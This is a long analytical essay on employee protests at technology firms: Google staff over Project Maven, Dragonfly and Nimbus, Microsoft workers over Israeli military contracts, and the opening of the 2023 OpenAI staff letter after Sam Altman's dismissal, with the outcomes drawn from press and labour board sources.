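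Google's internal documents show a much closer collaboration with the military than just supplying free software. According to a work timeline in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google engineers continually improved the product with the military, including its user interface. In October 2017 a team visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use it. Managers' emails summarised by Quartz show that Google also pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool that would let a user click on a building and see everything associated with it. Google's staff were therefore providing skilled labour, which they could in principle withdraw.

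The emails also show why Google wanted such a modest contract. Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and wrote that spending would grow to a budgeted $250 million a year. The Intercept took the larger figure to be Google's expected revenue, though it could also mean the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's cloud computing plans, the largest of which was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Because of Maven, the Pentagon had also sped up Google's security certification, which Black called "priceless".

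### From the first objections to the announcement

A campaign organiser using the pseudonym Kim told the writer Ben Tarnoff that some staff objected as soon as Google signed the contract. By January 2018 at least a dozen teams knew about it. A group from several parts of the company took its concerns to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and to the human resources and ethics compliance teams, which dismissed them. The group then described the project on Google's internal social network. Most staff outside the cloud division heard of Maven only in late February, five months after the contract began. Gizmodo published the story on 6 March.

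An open letter then asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and announce that Google would never build "warfare technology". Kim remembered about a hundred signatures on the first night and a thousand within a day. At a company-wide meeting the next day, an employee who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice staff had beyond the question session. Kim recalled that Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being able to ask was the voice they had, and that few companies would allow it. Another five or six hundred people signed that day.

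Executives responded mainly by holding more meetings. In April Greene told staff that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them, Fortune (2018) reported. The company also held three two-hour sessions open to any employee, one each for its American, European and Asian offices. By then many staff doubted what executives were telling them. Greene had said that the contract was worth only $9 million, but on 12 April the trade publication Defense One quoted a defence official who called Maven a "pathfinder" for further work with Google. Kim thought that exposing misleading statements like Greene's hurt the executives as much as anything else the campaign did.

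The campaign drew support from outside Google. In April the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, started a petition for other technology firms to refuse Pentagon work too. In May three academics published the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* under the name of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Its signers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised the Google co-founder Larry Page as a doctoral student. Kim said that the academics gave the campaign credibility and put heavy pressure on Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief scientist, who was also a Stanford professor.

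On 14 May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). Some objected to AI in drone warfare or to any military work, while others were more upset that executives had stopped listening. One concluded, "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google". Many wrote accounts of why they were leaving, and colleagues collected these in an internal document, where they also served as arguments to the employees who stayed.

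The table combines counts from The New York Times, Gizmodo, The Intercept, ICRAC, The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018) and Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018).

| 2018 | Staff signatures | Academics' signatures | Resignations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | More than 3,100 | Letter not yet out | None reported |
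| Mid-May | Nearly 4,000 | Nearly 300 | About a dozen |
| 1 June | More than 4,600 | More than 700 | At least 13 |
| 25 June | No new count | 1,179 | No new count |

Tarnoff's introduction to the interview puts the resignations in the "dozens", but the reports from the time support a figure close to 13.

In mid-May the campaign seemed to be failing. Gizmodo judged that it had done little to sway the company, and Kim recalled that some organisers were losing heart. More than 700 employees had joined an internal group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, and some were planning a public rally in San Francisco for July. On 31 May The Intercept published the leaked emails about the contract's expected growth. The next morning Greene told the cloud division at its weekly meeting that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ran out in March 2019, which Kim called "a huge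 surprise".

### The engineers who refused a task

The only known refusal of work was over a security feature, not Maven's drone software. Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division declined to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from all others on a network. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) is based on accounts from current and former employees; Google declined to comment. One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had agreed to postpone the feature after hearing the engineers' objections. Another said only that the engineers had managed to reduce its scope.

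Google said Maven itself used unclassified data, so the air gap mattered mainly for larger contracts. Amazon and Microsoft already had the government certificates required to hold secret or sensitive material, and Google did not. Without an air gap or something like it, Google might have struggled to win parts of JEDI. The nine had refused one of the tasks that the company's wider military plans depended on.

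Bloomberg noted, however, that the feature was not very difficult to build and that Google could easily have assigned other engineers to it. The nine engineers' influence came from their standing in the company and from an executive who was willing to listen. Hölzle had told engineers in a similar protest in 2013 that he supported them, when several threatened to resign over allegations that Google had assisted government surveillance. An employer less concerned about its engineers' opinion could have replaced the nine within days, and American labour law would probably not have protected them for refusing only part of their work.

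Colleagues admired the nine and called them the "Group of Nine", and Bloomberg's sources credited them with setting off the larger protests. But Kim did not mention them when describing how the campaign began, so it probably had more than one starting point.

### Why Google gave way

The most direct evidence is what Greene told staff on 1 June. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduced a Gizmodo passage citing three people, who said Greene told staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Greene added that Google had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) likewise reported that the company hoped to head off a staff rebellion.

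Google later gave a milder account of its decision. Its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, said in 2019 that the company had pressed "the reset button" until it could develop AI principles and a review process, and that the decision concerned one contract and not military work in general. This fits Greene's promise in April 2018 to sign nothing similar until the principles were ready, but it does not explain why Google stayed out after publishing them on 7 June. The principles would have allowed Google to renew the contract if Maven was as harmless as executives had been saying. Greene (2018) instead ruled out any follow-on Maven contract on the day the principles came out, in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*.

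Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven for the Pentagon, appeared alongside Walker. In FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven*, he argued that the Pentagon and Google had explained too little about the project, which allowed "wild stories" to spread. He insisted that Maven was not a weapons project and said that Google's leaders and the engineers working on it had given "tremendous support". Some of those engineers had felt ostracised by colleagues who objected. If Shanahan was right about the team, Google still had people willing to do the work and could have renewed the contract, even though the staff campaign was making Maven embarrassing.

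It did this with few signers, roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff by Bloomberg's estimate. Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, complained in Fortune (2021) that Google's military veterans and their families outnumbered the protesters. He thought the protesters had caught managers "flat-footed" and that the managers had not fully agreed with them. His complaint is a fair objection to any claim that the letter represented the whole workforce, since nobody held a vote and the views of the other 95 per cent are unknown. But there is little sign of an organised campaign to keep the contract. Kim said that executives had hoped some employees would defend Maven at the open meetings, and that nobody did.

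Press coverage is hard to separate from staff pressure because employees talked to reporters, whose stories then gave other employees new reasons to object. Executives had feared bad press from the start. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li warned colleagues by email that the contract would be "red meat to the media". On 8 June 2018, in an internal note that Bloomberg saw, Greene admitted that the $9 million figure was wrong and said a correction would have leaked and started "another 'press cycle'". Google's attempt to avoid that coverage helped to cause worse coverage. Conger, who had seen the executives' emails, told PBS News Hour that they discussed the company's image at length but the ethics much less.

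The evidence on recruitment is thinner. In a letter quoted in Synergia Foundation's *Google backs off*, staff warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", but no executive publicly gave hiring as the reason for the decision. The worry is still plausible because Google recruited its AI researchers from the same academic world as the people who signed the ICRAC letter, and Greene said the company's leading AI researchers had helped guide the principles.

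The decision was probably easier because $15 million was a trivial sum for Google. Giving up Maven meant losing a way into bigger contracts, but Google did not think it was giving up the contracts themselves, and it was still pursuing other Pentagon cloud work in late June. Executives could hope that conceding the most controversial project would calm staff enough for the rest to go ahead.

The best explanation is that staff made a small contract damaging to Google by turning it into a public scandal. Reporters would have had much less to write about without the staff, and the first Gizmodo story was partly about their anger. Because the contract was small, their success is weak evidence of what a similar campaign could do against a contract a company considered essential.

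### What staff won

The letter had demanded immediate cancellation. Greene refused on 7 June, writing that "Google Cloud honors its contracts", and Google kept working on Maven until the following March. The military therefore received the full 18 months of work it had paid for. Shanahan said the team "got products we were very pleased with".

The AI Principles partly met the letter's second demand. Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and to avoid technologies that "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. This was narrower than a promise never to build warfare technology, because software can help a military fight without being a weapon. Pichai said that work with governments and the military would continue "in many other areas", Fox News reported. The free-expression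 group ARTICLE 19 called the wording vague and said there was too little accountability in how Google would apply it.

In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, by far the largest contract at stake. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked certifications required for parts of the contract. The first reason came directly from the Maven dispute. The second had more to do with Google's late start in government work, though the engineers who refused to build the air gap may have made it harder to catch up. Staff were partly responsible for the withdrawal, but Google might have lost the bid anyway.

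None of this stopped the Pentagon from buying cloud computing. It awarded the JEDI contract to Microsoft in 2019, cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon, and divided the work among several suppliers under a new contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Google bid for the new contract and now holds a share of it, with the total capped at $9 billion, according to The Next Web.

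### Maven after Google

Google's rivals had competed for Maven from the beginning, in what Black described as a five-month race between leading AI companies, and Amazon's cloud was already handling some of the project's computing. In a March 2019 email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Walker told staff that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over Google's part of the work. Google had stopped supplying engineers and image-recognition tools, but that company would use ordinary Google Cloud computing for some of the work. Walker said Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

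Maven has since become a permanent part of the American military. Palantir, a data-analysis company that has always been open about its defence work, supplies the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to follow battlefield events and recognise targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the system was in use across the department. It is now a "program of record", a status that brings long-term funding, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026).

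Google's withdrawal may have delayed Maven somewhat or reduced its quality, but neither Shanahan nor Walker described a serious setback. The staff changed Google's deployment decision but did not stop the Pentagon from getting the technology elsewhere. Kim answered the argument that somebody else would build it anyway by saying that a refusal at one company encourages workers at others to refuse too. That could have stopped Maven only if staff at Palantir or Amazon had also refused, and the Pentagon found willing suppliers.

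Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles in February 2025. In a blog post quoted in the newsletter Memorandum, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a co-author cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by technology workers against military contracts, called the deleted clauses concessions that staff had won over Maven and accused executives of betraying them.

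The staff had no way to enforce those concessions, because the principles were a company policy that Google could rewrite once it saw more to gain than to lose by doing so. A union that had won the same promise in a collective agreement could have taken Google to arbitration for breaking it, at least until the agreement expired. But union contracts usually run for only a few years, and Google's voluntary pledge lasted more than six and a half years.

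By December 2025 Google was the first AI supplier on GenAI.mil, a platform for Pentagon staff. Organising against such work inside the company had also become harder. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, by the reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026), Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said that Google had since shut down its internal social network and many of the mailing lists where employees had first learned about the project.

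## Walkouts and sit-ins at Google and Microsoft, 2018 to 2025

Hardly anyone at Google stopped work over Maven. On 1 November 2018, five months after Diane Greene told staff that the contract would lapse, about 20,000 people walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Google's chief executive supported them in a memo, and its finance chief joined the walkout. In April 2024, a much smaller group occupied two Google offices to protest a contract with Israel, and the company dismissed or suspended about 50 people. Microsoft also dismissed employees who protested its work for Israel, but later stopped part of that work.

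### The Google walkout

In late October 2018, The New York Times reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, a former executive, a $90 million exit package despite finding a sexual misconduct accusation against him credible. Rubin disputed the story. Claire Stapleton, who worked at YouTube, emailed an internal list where women discussed their experiences at Google and suggested that they do something about it. She and a few others opened a shared document for concerns and demands, and the walkout followed within days (*How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists*, Los Angeles Times, 2019). The plan was public two days ahead, so executives had some notice, but nobody had voted on it. At that point, *Google Workers Are Planning a Walkout this Week. Here’s What They’re Protesting* (Dobush, 2018) put the number of people involved at more than 200.

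The day before the walkout, one estimate of turnout was 1,500, but 9to5Google (2018) reported nearly 4,000 people at the Mountain View headquarters alone and nearly 3,000 in New York. The organisers counted more than 20,000 people worldwide, including contractors, according to *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy* (Segarra, 2018). Truthout's *Inside the #MeToo Revolt at Google* divided that total by a workforce of nearly 95,000 to get more than 20 per cent. But Google had about as many contractors as employees, so a fairer figure is probably nearer a tenth. Even that is about double the share of staff who signed the Maven letter, although walking out required much more of people than signing.

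On the day of the Google Walkout, the organizers published five demands, some with several parts. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* (2019) compared the demands with what Google had done.

| Demand | Google's response within a year |
|---|---|
| End forced arbitration of harassment and discrimination claims | Optional for sexual harassment and assault claims from November 2018, and for all full-time employees' disputes from February 2019 |
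| Let staff bring a colleague to meetings with human resources | Granted, but each colleague may do this only twice a year |
| Publish data on pay gaps | No response |
| Publish a report on harassment cases | A report for staff only |
| A safe, anonymous way to report misconduct, open to contractors | A promise to review the process and set up a dedicated team; contractors' agencies keep their own procedures |
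| Have the chief diversity officer report to the chief executive | No change |
| Put an employee representative on the board | No response |

Forced arbitration required employees to take complaints to a private process sponsored by the company instead of suing in open court. Google made its first concession a week after the walkout, but Quartz's *Read Google CEO Sundar Pichai’s full memo outlining updated sexual-harassment policies* pointed out that it did not clearly cover contractors. Two employees, Tanuja Gupta and Vicki Tardif, thought it far too narrow and formed a group that lobbied Congress outside working hours for a national ban. Days before Gupta was to present the bill at a press conference with members of Congress, Google dropped mandatory arbitration for all full-time employees. This final concession covered more kinds of dispute than the organisers had asked for, but it took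 three more months of campaigning and the prospect of an awkward press conference to win it.

Google could make all these concessions without giving employees a say in how executives ran the business. A board seat would have given them a say over both products and personnel. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer who had long represented colleagues' concerns to management, was most disappointed by Google's refusal to grant the board seat.

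The executives' support also made the walkout easier for Google to withstand. Some organisers felt that management was treating it as a company picnic, and asked why the finance chief, Ruth Porat, did not use her position to implement the demands if she agreed with them. The stoppage lasted a few hours, cost Google little and hardly disrupted its work. In the following year its parent company, Alphabet, set revenue records and added more than 18,000 employees. Any pressure Google felt came from embarrassment and fear of losing staff's goodwill.

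Two of the organisers soon complained of retaliation. *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) describes an internal letter in which Stapleton wrote that, two months after the walkout, managers told her she would be demoted and lose half her team. She said that after she complained, they gave her work to others and told her to take medical leave, although she was not ill. By her account, Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer. Meredith Whittaker, who had also campaigned against Maven, wrote that managers told her to give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied any retaliation and said that it often reorganised teams.

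About 10,000 people watched the two women's town hall on the subject, live or recorded, according to an internal posting quoted by Fortune (2019). Staff held a sit-in on 1 May 2019, with a couple of hundred people taking part in New York. Some employees also declined to interview job candidates, a tactic a few had first tried during the Maven dispute. By the autumn Stapleton, Whittaker and Fong-Jones had all left. Hirschman's warning about exit fits this case well, since Google lost several of its most experienced internal critics within a year of the largest protest in its history.

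### Dragonfly and the pledge to strike

While organisers were planning the walkout, employees were also campaigning against Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would block material on subjects such as human rights and democracy. Google had withdrawn its search service from China in 2010. Most employees learned of the new project from The Intercept in August 2018, and some had worked on parts of it without knowing what the parts were for. In an open letter that month, staff wrote, "To make ethical choices, Googlers need to know what we're building." Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned, citing Dragonfly, and thought he was the sixth or seventh person to do so.

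Sundar Pichai described the project as an experiment at a very early stage. The Register (2018) reported that people working on it said managers were pressing them to have it ready for early 2019.

In late November 2018, Google employees published a letter calling on the company to cancel Dragonfly, in support of a campaign by Amnesty International. They objected to "technologies that aid the powerful in oppressing the vulnerable", wherever that happened. They signed their real names on a public website, so Google could easily identify them. According to BuzzFeed News' *Google Workers Openly Ask Bosses To Cancel The Company’s Secret, Censored Search*, the number of signatories grew from 12 to nearly 200 in a day. By the end of the week there were more than 600.

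On 29 November The Intercept reported that executives had limited the involvement of Google's privacy and security teams in Dragonfly. Google replied that privacy reviews were "non-negotiable", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Some Google staff members collect money for strike fund*. Gizmodo's *More Than 600 Google Employees Are Demanding an End to Project Dragonfly* (2018) reported that Fong-Jones then called for a mass walkout if the company approved Dragonfly without proper oversight by those teams. She offered to match the first $100,000 that colleagues pledged to a strike fund.

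They reached that sum in about three hours. The Verge's *Google employees raise more than $200,000 in pledges for strike fund* (2018) put the early total at $115,000 from 19 current and two former employees, before Fong-Jones's own contribution. She wanted the money to protect especially people on H-1B visas, whose right to stay in the United States depends on their job. She also suggested a similar fund for a mass resignation. Boing Boing (2018) reported that she proposed that the Tech Workers Coalition create a non-profit to hold the money. By early December the fund stood at about $250,000, according to *Meet the Google engineer getting its workers ready to strike* (2018).

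This pledge was more than a walkout but well short of a voted strike. As a union would, Fong-Jones named the condition for a stoppage in advance, which gave the employer a chance to avoid it, and started raising money so that people could stay out for longer than an afternoon. But the donors had promised to give cash rather than to stop work, and CNBC's *Google employees are so angry about how Google handled plans* (2018) noted that even the cash pledges were not binding. Nobody had the authority to decide whether Google had broken the condition. If executives had launched Dragonfly after a hurried privacy review, supporters would have disagreed about whether the strike was on. A union with a valid ballot can settle the matter by setting a strike date.

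The fund was also small for its purpose. Median pay at Google was almost $200,000 a year, so $250,000 would have replaced a week's wages for about 65 people. It would have gone further if only visa holders and others at special risk had drawn on it. Google's executives could see from the pledges that 21 people cared enough to offer more than $5,000 each on average, but they could learn little about how many would strike.

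The condition was shrewd because Google could meet it by following its own stated policy, whereas a demand to cancel the project would have required executives to back down in public.

Kowitt reported that by the end of December Google had told everyone working on Dragonfly that they would move to other projects, so nobody had to strike. The open letter, the Intercept story and the strike pledge had appeared within three days of one another, so their effects are impossible to separate, and human rights groups were also pressing Google. Pichai had said in October that he did not know whether Google "would or could" launch in China, so the project might have failed anyway. Staff can reasonably claim that they made the project harder to continue, but the case for crediting the strike fund in particular is weaker.

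Some Google employees kept watching Dragonfly after the project had supposedly ended. In March 2019 they reported about 900 changes to its code between December and February, which Google called "wholly inaccurate speculation", according to TechSpot (2019). Google did not publicly say it had terminated the project until that July, when Karan Bhatia, an executive, told a Senate committee. Bhatia did not rule out other work for China, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated*. Whether or not the report about the code was right, only employees could have checked it, and only while Google let them see each other's work.

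### How Google narrowed internal discussion

The 2018 protests depended on Google's unusual openness. Staff could read about one another's projects, run thousands of mailing lists, and question the founders at a weekly meeting called TGIF. Laura Nolan later recalled that after Maven, Google closed many of the lists and its internal social network.

TGIF, Google's weekly company-wide meeting, was affected first. In August 2018 somebody leaked Pichai's and Sergey Brin's remarks about Dragonfly to a New York Times reporter, who tweeted them during the meeting. "Nothing of interest is going to be said at TGIF anymore," Colin McMillen, an engineer who later left, told Kowitt. Google argued that a company of more than 100,000 people had outgrown a single weekly meeting, and it began holding separate meetings on particular topics.

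Google issued new community guidelines in 2019. It banned slurs in work documents, required a trained moderator for every online group, and by August was discouraging political talk on internal channels. Moderators of some large lists asked people to take politics elsewhere. The company also removed an employee's post about its hiring of a former Homeland Security official. The National Labor Relations Board had made Google tell staff that it could not stop them from discussing working conditions. The new rules could therefore have the most effect on arguments about products and customers, where employees had the least legal protection.

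A Google spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that employees themselves had asked for clearer rules. That is believable. In 2017 people sympathetic to James Damore, an engineer whom Google fired over a memo against its diversity policies, leaked colleagues' internal comments to right-wing websites, and those colleagues, including Fong-Jones, received violent threats. She also opposed leaks about products, because they gave executives a good excuse to share less. Years earlier she had helped persuade Google to drop the real-name rule on its social media site, and she thought this had worked because the two sides trusted each other to negotiate in private. Publicity helped the Maven campaigners a great deal, but it made such private negotiation much less likely.

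Google also began dismissing activists. On 25 November 2019 it fired four software engineers (Bergen and Eidelson, 2019, *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint*). A year later the labour board's prosecutors alleged that Google had illegally spied on several organisers and fired two people, Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers. Both were among several critics of Google's contracts with the US border agency and its hiring of consultants known for opposing unions, according to Fortune's *Google illegally fired two activist employees, NLRB says* (2020). Google said they had broken its data security rules. The case revealed Project Vivian, the company's programme for countering staff activism, but the workers settled privately before any judge ruled on the dismissals, according to Dave and Love.

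In 2024, Google was still restricting staff discussion. After a federal judge ruled in August that the company was an illegal monopolist in online search, Kent Walker emailed staff telling them not to discuss the case. Fang (2024), in *News & Commentary*, reported that the Alphabet Workers Union filed a charge over the instruction.

### The Nimbus sit-ins

By then Google had made its most severe response to a protest, after employees occupied parts of its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, in April 2024. They opposed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, because they believed Israel was using the technology to kill people in Gaza, which Google denied. Police arrested nine people. Google then dismissed or put on leave about 50, according to a complaint to the labour board described by Newsday.

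Google kept the Nimbus contract, which was harder for protesters to stop than Maven. Google shared the $1.2 billion contract with Amazon, but even part of that was far more than the $15 million it expected from Maven. Maven was also due for renewal, so Google could let it lapse without breaking a promise to its customer. The Nimbus protesters wanted Google to abandon a contract it was already carrying out, which Greene had refused to do even for Maven.

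The dismissed workers filed their complaint on 29 April 2024 and asked for their jobs back. The NLRB docket, *Google, LLC* (2024), listed the case as open in May 2026, with no ruling. Two years is long enough for most people to have found other work, though the Baltimore machinists waited longer.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A group of Microsoft employees launched a campaign called No Azure for Apartheid in May 2024, petitioning the company to end its contracts with the Israeli government for Azure, its cloud computing service. That October, Microsoft fired two workers who had organised a lunchtime vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, Fortune (2025) reported. It fired two more in April 2025 after they interrupted its 50th anniversary celebration, according to the campaigners' account in Fortune (2025). Microsoft did not announce the withdrawal of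 any service from the Israeli military during this period.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Protests at Microsoft's headquarters grew, and some employees occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* reports that Microsoft fired four people. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025) reports that about a dozen employees lost their jobs or were arrested over the whole campaign.

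On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Hossam Nasr, an organiser Microsoft had dismissed, called this "a significant and unprecedented win" but complained that it covered only "a small subset of services to only one unit", according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*. Rights groups including Amnesty International also considered it too narrow and, in a letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), urged Microsoft to suspend any business contributing to abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies.

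The Guardian's report seems to have prompted this decision more directly than the staff's campaign did. Smith wrote that Microsoft had acted after reviewing the report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025). The dates support him, although Microsoft had an obvious reason to credit journalists over people it had just fired. Employees had campaigned for nearly 15 months before the report without getting any services cut, and Microsoft blocked some services seven weeks after it. The reporters had evidence of a specific use by one customer, while the protesters had mostly been asking the company to break with the whole Israeli government. Microsoft said its own review had found support for parts of the reporters' account.

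The staff still deserve some credit. Executives knew that their own employees would read the findings, and without that pressure Microsoft might have investigated more slowly or accepted the customer's assurances. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, published by AFSC, a Quaker organisation that campaigns on the issue, lists employees, shareholders and rights groups among those who put pressure on the company. If employees also supplied some of the Guardian's information, they deserve much more credit, though for leaking rather than protesting.

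The decision probably did little to limit the surveillance itself because, as with Maven, the customer had other suppliers. Within days of the Guardian's report, Unit 8200 had moved the intercepted calls off Microsoft's servers and was planning to transfer them to Amazon. Microsoft cut off the services weeks after the data had been moved.

The two people fired over the vigil took their case to the labour board and lost. In July 2026 the board's Division of Advice, which tells regional offices how to handle difficult charges, concluded in NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190* (2026) that the dismissals were lawful. It found that the event was meant to press Microsoft to cut ties with Israel, draw attention to Gaza and raise money for relief, none of which concerned employees' own working conditions. The original petition had included one workplace demand, for the safety of Palestinian,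 Arab, Muslim and allied staff, but people reading the vigil invitation could reach it only by following a series of links.

The workers also argued that dealings with Israel could damage Microsoft's reputation, which would hurt its profits and in turn their pay. The lawyers rejected this link as too remote, citing earlier decisions that the law does not protect efforts to change a company's product or general direction. This almost directly answers the question that *Eastex* left open, and the answer is discouraging for staff who object to how a customer uses an AI system.

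The memo does not bind the board or the courts, as *September 4, 2026* (Decker, 2026) points out, but it indicates how the current general counsel will treat similar cases. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), written by lawyers who represent employers, concludes that a real workplace demand must be one of the protest's own objectives. Staff could include such a demand, for instance a right to refuse military assignments, in the invitation. But the memo also quotes a court's warning against "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one", much the same objection that Lord Cross raised in Britain. The Nimbus protesters' case looks weak by this reasoning, since they had a similar aim and used a method that the law protects even less.

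### Why the companies reacted so differently

| Action | People involved | Aim | What happened to participants | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google walkout, November 2018 | About 20,000 | Change how Google handles harassment | Executives voiced support; two organisers later alleged retaliation | Ended forced arbitration for employees; ignored the demand for a board seat |
| Dragonfly letter and strike pledge, November 2018 | More than 600 signers; 21 early donors | Stop a product | No known dismissals for signing | Ended the project |
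| Google sit-in, May 2019 | A couple of hundred in New York | End retaliation | No known dismissals for taking part | Denied retaliation |
| Nimbus sit-ins, April 2024 | Dozens | End a customer's contract | About 50 dismissed or put on leave | Kept the contract |
| Microsoft protests, 2024 to 2025 | Small groups, and a large crowd at one event | End a customer's contracts | About a dozen fired or arrested | Cut some services to one military unit |

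The number of participants partly explains the pattern. Google could not have dismissed 20,000 people without crippling itself, while losing 50 had no visible effect on the company. But Google seems to have left the Dragonfly signers alone, although they were fewer than 1 per cent of employees and had given their names publicly. People who only sign a letter may therefore not need the protection that large numbers give to those who stop work.

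Whether staff are punished seems to depend more on disruption than on the opinions they express. Microsoft's treatment of the vigil's two organisers is good evidence, because the labour board's lawyers looked at what the company had tolerated beforehand. One organiser had been emailing senior leaders and posting about Gaza since 2023. Microsoft disciplined this employee for two offensive comments, but took no action over the other messages, the petition or the launch of the campaign. It fired both organisers after they went ahead with an event on company property despite repeated instructions from security staff.

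Google's record is less consistent. It appears to have tolerated a sit-in in May 2019, but it responded to two others in 2024 with mass dismissals. The 2019 protesters had a familiar employment grievance and met to share their stories, while the 2024 protesters stayed until the police came. But the organisers Google fired in late 2019 had not occupied anything. If the labour board's prosecutors were right about them, Google was by then also punishing people for organising.

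The subject of a protest is a better guide to whether the company gives way. Google could change its arbitration policy without losing a customer, and Dragonfly had no customers yet, but Nimbus had paying customers. Amazon also fits this pattern. After almost 1,800 of its employees walked out over climate change in September 2019, Jeff Bezos promised to speed up the company's move to renewable energy. This affected the power Amazon bought but did not require it to turn away the oil and gas companies that used its cloud. Microsoft is a partial exception because it cut services to a paying customer, but it did so after finding evidence of a particular misuse and kept the rest of the relationship.

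Nolan gives more weight to the labour market, arguing that layoffs and the hope of replacing engineers with AI have left staff with less leverage than they had in 2018. This is plausible for the Nimbus dismissals, which followed large job cuts across the industry. But Google was already firing activists in November 2019, when it was still hiring quickly and its engineers could easily find other jobs. By then, executives had seen that they could lose well-known organisers without hurting revenue or recruitment. The weaker job market later made dismissal more frightening for potential protesters.

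## The OpenAI resignation threat of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and 747 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Google could dismiss about 50 people over Nimbus and carry on as before, but OpenAI faced losing nearly all its staff. Altman was back five days after his dismissal. No other staff action at an AI developer has won so much so quickly. The signers wanted to reverse a decision by the board, the only body with the authority to overrule OpenAI's management. They did not ask the company to refuse a customer or hold back a model.

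### What the board was for

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company that could take outside investment and give its staff a financial stake, but the non-profit's board kept control. By 2023 Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion but had no vote in choosing the directors. In its announcement of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) stressed that most directors were independent, that the independent directors held no equity, and that the board's fundamental responsibility was to advance the mission.

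A non-profit board's main power is to choose and remove the chief executive, because it does not run the organisation day to day. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury this in May 2026 as a paid expert for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. Schizer said it is appropriate for directors to dismiss a chief executive if they conclude that the person is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. The structure included no similar defence against pressure from employees.

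The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outside members were McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever and the three outside members made a majority.

### From the dismissal to the return

Those four signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November, and OpenAI announced his dismissal the next day. The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but expected him to stay as an employee. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people were leaving, among them the director of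 research, Jakub Pachocki. A few people had therefore resigned before anyone wrote a letter threatening to do so.

Altman and Brockman spent the weekend negotiating their return with the board. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed the exchange in a deposition in October 2025. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that this was not such a case.

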